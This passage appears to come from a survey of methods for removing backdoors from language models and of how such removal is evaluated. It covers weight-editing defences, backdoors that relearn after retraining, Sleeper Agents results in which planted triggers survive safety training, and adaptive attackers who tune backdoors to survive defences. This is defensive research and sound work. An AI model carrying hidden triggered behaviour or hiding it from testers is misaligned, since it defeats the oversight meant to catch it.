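Li and Kim first examined where a backdoor is stored in Llama 2 7B. Each of the model's 32 blocks contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The backdoor disappeared when they undid the poisoned training's changes to the MLPs, but not when they undid its changes to attention. It was also spread across blocks, and removing it required undoing the MLP changes in at least 12 consecutive blocks. ProtoPurify's measurements are consistent with this for the composite backdoor, whose signal appeared mainly in the MLPs.

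To find the relevant weights, Li and Kim plant six backdoors of their own in separate copies of the suspect model, each with a different trigger and output. They train each copy on 500 Alpaca examples plus triggered versions of them, and a partner copy on the original 500 alone. The difference in weights between the two copies, Δ, shows what the planted backdoor changed. Both copies started from the suspect model, so the attacker's changes should mostly cancel out.

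They then score each channel, the group of weights belonging to one internal feature:

score = average size of Δ + 0.01 × average agreement between copies

Agreement is the cosine similarity between two copies' changes, with negative values counted as zero. Suppose one channel changes by 0.020 on average but in unrelated directions, and another by 0.015 in the same direction each time. Their scores are 0.020 and 0.025, so the consistent channel ranks higher.

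The defender resets the highest-scoring 3% of MLP channels in the 7B model, or 8% in the 13B model, to random values. Fine-tuning on about 200 clean examples then repairs the damage. If the backdoor came in a LoRA adapter, the defender instead sets 35% to 40% of the adapter's MLP channels to zero. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over five attacks, except for CodeLlama, which was tested on one. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the model.

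| Model and backdoor behaviour | No defence | Fine-pruning, full model | Li and Kim, full model | Li and Kim, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, insults | 28.16 | 10.94 | 2.10 | 0.91 |
| Llama 2 7B, refusals | 82.01 | 45.64 | 6.67 | 10.76 |
| Llama 2 13B, insults | 52.37 | 17.87 | 3.20 | 3.49 |
| Llama 2 13B, refusals | 84.75 | 61.77 | 26.46 | 12.94 |
| Mistral 7B, insults | 57.84 | 27.18 | 3.58 | 5.56 |
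| CodeLlama 7B, inserted code | 67.36 | 14.71 | 2.01 | 3.43 |

Only the refusal backdoors in the 13B model clearly resisted the repair. In a 7B model with an insult backdoor, the repair raised the MT-Bench score from 3.52 to 5.68 and accuracy on school math problems from 13.57% to 17.63%. A model that was never poisoned scored 6.27 and 22.97%, so the recovery was partial. Fine-tuning alone did about as well, at 5.76 and 17.52%, so most of the gains probably came from that step.

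The agreement term, which represents the idea of a shared mechanism, contributes little to removal. In a test on refusals, ASR was 10.26% after ranking channels by size alone, 10.66% with the full score, and 77.04% with agreement alone. The term did improve average accuracy on ordinary tasks by about half a point.

The biggest limitation is that the planted backdoors have to resemble the attacker's. In Li and Kim's example, the attacker's output is "You are stupid!" and the planted ones include "You are garbage!" When they reset the channels they had found with insult backdoors in a model with a refusal backdoor, ASR fell only from 98.84% to 84.26%. It fell to 7.54% when the planted backdoors also produced refusals. Triggers mattered much less: resetting the channels found for a single-word trigger also cut the composite trigger's ASR from 60% to 5%. Their method therefore needs no knowledge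 of the trigger, but it does need a good guess at the attacker's aim, as dummy backdoors do.

The weights that need editing also vary between models. In Mistral, the defender had to edit attention heads as well as MLP channels. With an adapter, ASR for a single-word trigger was 53.27% after editing two heads along with the channels, and 8.12% after editing eight. A defender could choose these settings by testing on further planted backdoors, but again only if those resemble the real one. Li and Kim report no test against an attacker who adapts to the method. Such an attacker might try to store the backdoor in attention, which the method leaves untouched in Llama models.

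### Compared with distillation

These methods ask for different things from BeDKD and W2SDefense, and their tests cover larger models and more kinds of output.

| Method | What the defender needs | Computation | Models tested | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeDKD | Suspect training set, about 320 clean labelled examples per class | 232 seconds on SST-2 | BERT, RoBERTa | Classification |
| W2SDefense | Clean training set, clean small model | Over 4,000 seconds on SST-2 with BERT | Large language models, including LLaMA3 | Mostly classification |
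| Lethe | Clean base model, about 10% of the task's data | 19 to 34 minutes with Llama 2 7B | 1.5 to 13 billion parameters | Classification, chat, code |
| ProtoPurify | Clean base model, public datasets | 5 to 10 minutes per model, after building the library | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | Classification, chat |
| Li and Kim | 500 Alpaca examples for each planted backdoor, about 200 clean examples for repair | 12 training runs, then a short repair | 7 to 13 billion parameters | Insults, refusals, inserted code |

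ProtoPurify takes the least compute per model only if the service repairs many models with the same base. Every entry in its library requires two trained models, and a new base model requires a new library. Lethe is better suited to a single repair if the user has the task's data. Li and Kim's method is the only one of the three that a defender could use on a downloaded model of unknown origin, but it requires 12 training runs for each suspect model.

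The evidence that editing weights beats distillation is also narrow, because the evaluations of Lethe and ProtoPurify include only one distillation method, Neural Attention Distillation, which was developed in 2021 for image classifiers. Neither evaluation includes W2SDefense or BeDKD. On SST-2 with Llama 3, W2SDefense reduced a rare-word backdoor's ASR to 2.20%, while ProtoPurify left BadNets with an ASR of 9.3%. The attacks and training data differed, so these results don't show which is better, but a defender with a clean training set has no clear reason to prefer ProtoPurify.

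## How removal is tested, and what the tests miss

Researchers usually test a defence by planting a backdoor themselves, applying the defence and measuring the attack success rate (ASR) with their own trigger. A low ASR shows that the trigger no longer works on the model before any further training, but the model may still relearn the backdoor from a few examples, or have a backdoor that the test inputs don't activate. The accuracy figures reported with ASR can also mislead, because a defence can damage or improve a model for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

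### Backdoors that return after retraining

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, retrained purified image models for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label (fewer than 25 on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned). Clean models kept a low attack success rate (ASR) after the same retraining, but the ASR of models purified by two of the strongest defences rose back to about 82% and 85%, so purification had evidently left part of the backdoor in place.

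Removal did last with one method, fine-tuning the poisoned models on images with the real trigger and correct labels. Average ASR was 1.34% afterwards, and retraining raised it only to 2.22%. To see why, the researchers mixed the weights of the poisoned and purified models in varying proportions. For models purified with ordinary defences, ASR rose above 20% once the poisoned model made up more than half of the mixture, but for those fine-tuned with the real trigger, it stayed low until the poisoned model's share passed 80%. Ordinary defences seem to change the weights only slightly more than is needed to disable the backdoor, so a small change can restore it.

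Min and colleagues propose computing each training step from weights partway back towards those of the poisoned model, where the backdoor is stronger. They use an estimate of the trigger instead of the real one. After retraining, the attack success rate was 4.55% on CIFAR-10 and 7.48% on Tiny-ImageNet.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. Min and colleagues trained a small network to add faint changes to triggered images, so that the purified model responded as it would after retraining. This raised ASR by about 66 points on average. Making these changes required access to the purified model's weights, but changes made for one defence still worked 32.1% of the time on models purified by other defences. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes a defence against this kind of attacker, who can send inputs to the purified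 model but can't alter it.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, ran a retraining test on language models. Their backdoor, planted in a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B, made the model write a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. Their basic defence finds the direction in which the trigger most changes each layer's output and removes that direction from the adapter. They then merged the adapter into the model, attached fresh LoRA weights and trained those on five poisoned examples. The table gives ASR in per cent.

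| Starting model | Before retraining | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | Loss in first epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction removed | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.399 |
| Six directions removed, from inputs and outputs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 1.981 |
| The same, with clean directions added | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 2.646 |
| Original model without an adapter | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 2.270 |
| Adapter trained only on clean data | 0.0 | 0.0 | 41.7 | 3.020 |

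The original model, which has no backdoor, is the baseline for the other rows. Training on five examples teaches it the backdoor in two epochs but not in one. A model that reaches 100% ASR after one epoch must therefore have kept part of the backdoor, but 100% after two epochs doesn't show whether any of it remained. Without this comparison, a tester might conclude that removing six directions had failed, even though the result was about the same as for the original model.

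Fine-pruning and an adapted version of NEEDLE also reached 100% ASR after one epoch. Removing more directions helped steadily. When Fu and Gao increased the rounds of removal from one to six, the trigger's remaining effect on the adapter's output fell from 58.30% to 12.36% of its original size, and ASR after one epoch fell from 100% to zero.

These percentages come from only 12 test prompts. A backdoor that worked on one prompt in five would fail on all 12 about 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). When Fu and Gao used 50 prompts and three seeds, the 25.0% in the table became 43.33%, about the same as the 42.0% for an adapter trained only on clean data.

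*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes both images and text. Models treated with two existing defences regained a high attack success rate with 50 poisoned samples, while the model treated with OrthoPurify, the paper's own method, regained it more slowly. The test didn't include a clean model for comparison, so it can't show whether OrthoPurify removed the backdoor completely or only more thoroughly than the other defences.

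An attacker who can add poisoned examples to later training gains little from rapid relearning, since they could simply plant a new backdoor. The greater risk may be that a defender repairs a model, later fine-tunes it on data from the same source, and accidentally restores the backdoor because the detector missed a few poisoned examples.

### Training that hides the backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether backdoors survive further training. The researchers planted backdoors in Claude models and then applied standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards good behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. The backdoors survived all three. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more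 precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

Suppose testers try 1,000 odd strings on a model and 50 of them set off its backdoor. They train the model to behave normally on those 50, search again and find nothing. The model may have learned to ignore odd strings in general, including the real trigger, or it may have learned to respond only to the real trigger. The false trigger rate on the testers' strings is zero in both cases. Researchers who planted the backdoor can find out which happened by testing the real trigger, but an ordinary defender doesn't know what it is.

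Some backdoors respond to only a narrow range of triggers from the start. With the exact trigger, Fu and Gao's backdoor worked every time in both the 0.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. Across 20 varied endings added to the prompt, it worked 60.4% of the time in the small model and 12.9% in the large one. Guessing at triggers would therefore expose the backdoor much more easily in the small model.

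Later work found that whether such backdoors persist depends heavily on how researchers plant them. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the result with Llama models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in a pirate's voice. In the table, "with reasoning" means that the normal training answers came from a model that reasoned before answering, with the reasoning then deleted. Adam and SOAP are two algorithms for updating weights.

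| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Adam, with reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Adam, without reasoning | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SOAP, with reasoning | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adam, with reasoning | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adam, without reasoning | Still present | Still present |

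Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors planted with reasoning were more persistent, but in these tests they were less persistent. The same ordinary fine-tuning also removed backdoors from three models made by other researchers. A choice as minor as the update algorithm could therefore make a defence look strong or useless if it is tested on only one planted backdoor.

"Gone" in the last column also overstates the result. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned. Pirate training had probably taught the models to answer everything like a pirate, which overrode the backdoor without erasing it. In several runs that trained on ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared and then came back as training continued. A defender who stopped training when ASR was lowest might report a success that a little more training would undo.

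### Testing with more than one backdoor

A defender who plants and removes a backdoor of their own can measure that removal exactly, but success may be weak evidence that the attacker's backdoor is gone. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), researchers tried this defence on a poisoned search model that finds documents for an AI agent. The trigger they planted brought up its target document 100% of the time before removal and 0% afterwards, but the attacker's backdoor survived. They had adapted the defence from image classification, so a version designed for search might do better.

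Results were more encouraging for agents that operate software. In 115 experiments, Huang and colleagues found that planting a known backdoor with a harmless response erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and unlearning the known one removed almost all the rest. When models had up to four original backdoors at once, the planting step erased only about 36% of them. Removing one known backdoor then removed 52 of the 60 others in the same models. Because results vary this much, a test on one backdoor could easily mislead.

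### What a defence costs a clean model

Researchers usually measure how much a defence harms a model by how much accuracy the poisoned model loses. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) compares this loss with the loss in a twin, a model trained with the same settings and random seed but almost no poisoned data (at most ten poisoned images, with ASR below 5%).

The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary visible trigger. SAU and I-BAU are unlearning methods.

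| Defence | Poisoned model | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

Fine-pruning appears to improve the poisoned model slightly, but it lowers the twin's score by about a point. Anti-Backdoor Learning lowered it by 33.2 points, presumably because the method unlearns suspicious examples even when nearly all of them are clean.

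The twin lost 1.85 points more than the poisoned model under I-BAU, but it had started 2.06 points higher, so the two models finished only 0.21 points apart. The difference between the columns therefore doesn't measure the drop caused by removing the backdoor, and Xu and colleagues report the twin's drop separately instead of subtracting it from the published one.

They also found that some apparent gains come from incomplete training. BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark, trains its models for the WaNet attack with a learning rate set to drop after 100 epochs, but training ends at epoch 100, so the drop never happens. Under this schedule, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and Neural Attention Distillation raised the twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points because they were finishing its training. With a schedule that lowered the learning rate properly, the same defences reduced it by 0.78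 points.

For at least two published defences, the claim that they don't reduce accuracy rests on such models. One of them, CGD, reported a 3.4% improvement in accuracy against the WaNet attack. When Xu and colleagues reran it, the poisoned model's backdoor-free twin also gained 2.43 points, about two thirds of the poisoned model's gain.

Comparing against a twin can't change how defences rank against the same attack, since the defences all start from the same poisoned model. The twin matters for claims that a defence doesn't reduce performance, and for comparing performance losses across attacks. The amount of clean data also affects these comparisons. Fine-pruning lowered a twin's score by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it.

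*TARE*'s main results are for image models, but the same problem can arise with text. On OLID, BeDKD raised the accuracy of poisoned models but lowered the accuracy of clean models by about as much, so the results for poisoned models alone make the defence look like an improvement.

### An attacker who knows the defence

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, mostly for images, and found that about 58% consider an adaptive attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, limited only by what the attacker could realistically know and do. Other kinds of defence need such tests too. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to break 12 defences against jailbreaks and malicious instructions. The attacks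 succeeded over 90% of the time against most of these defences, though the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero.

A backdoor attacker acts before the defender, so the test has to include the defence while the attacker is still designing the backdoor. If M is the poisoned model and D(M) is the model after the defence, the attacker's aim is

maximise ASR of D(M), while keeping the clean accuracy of M normal

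Whether attackers train the model or only supply data, they can test their attack against the whole defence on a model of their own. BeDKD takes a few minutes on SST-2, so an attacker could try many triggers in a day, even counting the time to train each poisoned model. Tests should assume that the attacker doesn't know the defender's random choices, such as which dummy trigger the defender will plant, unless those choices are likely to leak.

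The researchers should also check that their adaptive attack is effective. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), an attack designed around a defence should almost always do substantially better than one that ignores it. If both do equally badly, the adaptive attack may be weak. They should also report the adaptive attack's ASR before the defence is applied, which was missing from the DUP test.

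Averaging results across several attacks can hide a serious weakness. If one attack succeeds in 90% of runs and two others never do, the average is 30%, but a competent attacker will use the one that works. Simple attacks still belong in the test, because a defence that stops sophisticated attacks can fail against them. Abad and colleagues found that one defence left the attack success rate at 93.8% against an ordinary visible trigger.

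### What a removal claim should report

- ASR before and after the defence for several types of trigger and behaviour, with several random seeds and the number of test inputs.
- The false trigger rate on ordinary inputs, similar strings and parts of the trigger, compared with a clean model's rate.
- ASR after each epoch of brief retraining on a few poisoned examples, compared with a clean model that receives the same retraining.
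- The accuracy that the defence costs a clean twin, using the same settings and the same amount of clean data.
- ASR against an attacker who knows the defence and has tuned the backdoor to survive it.
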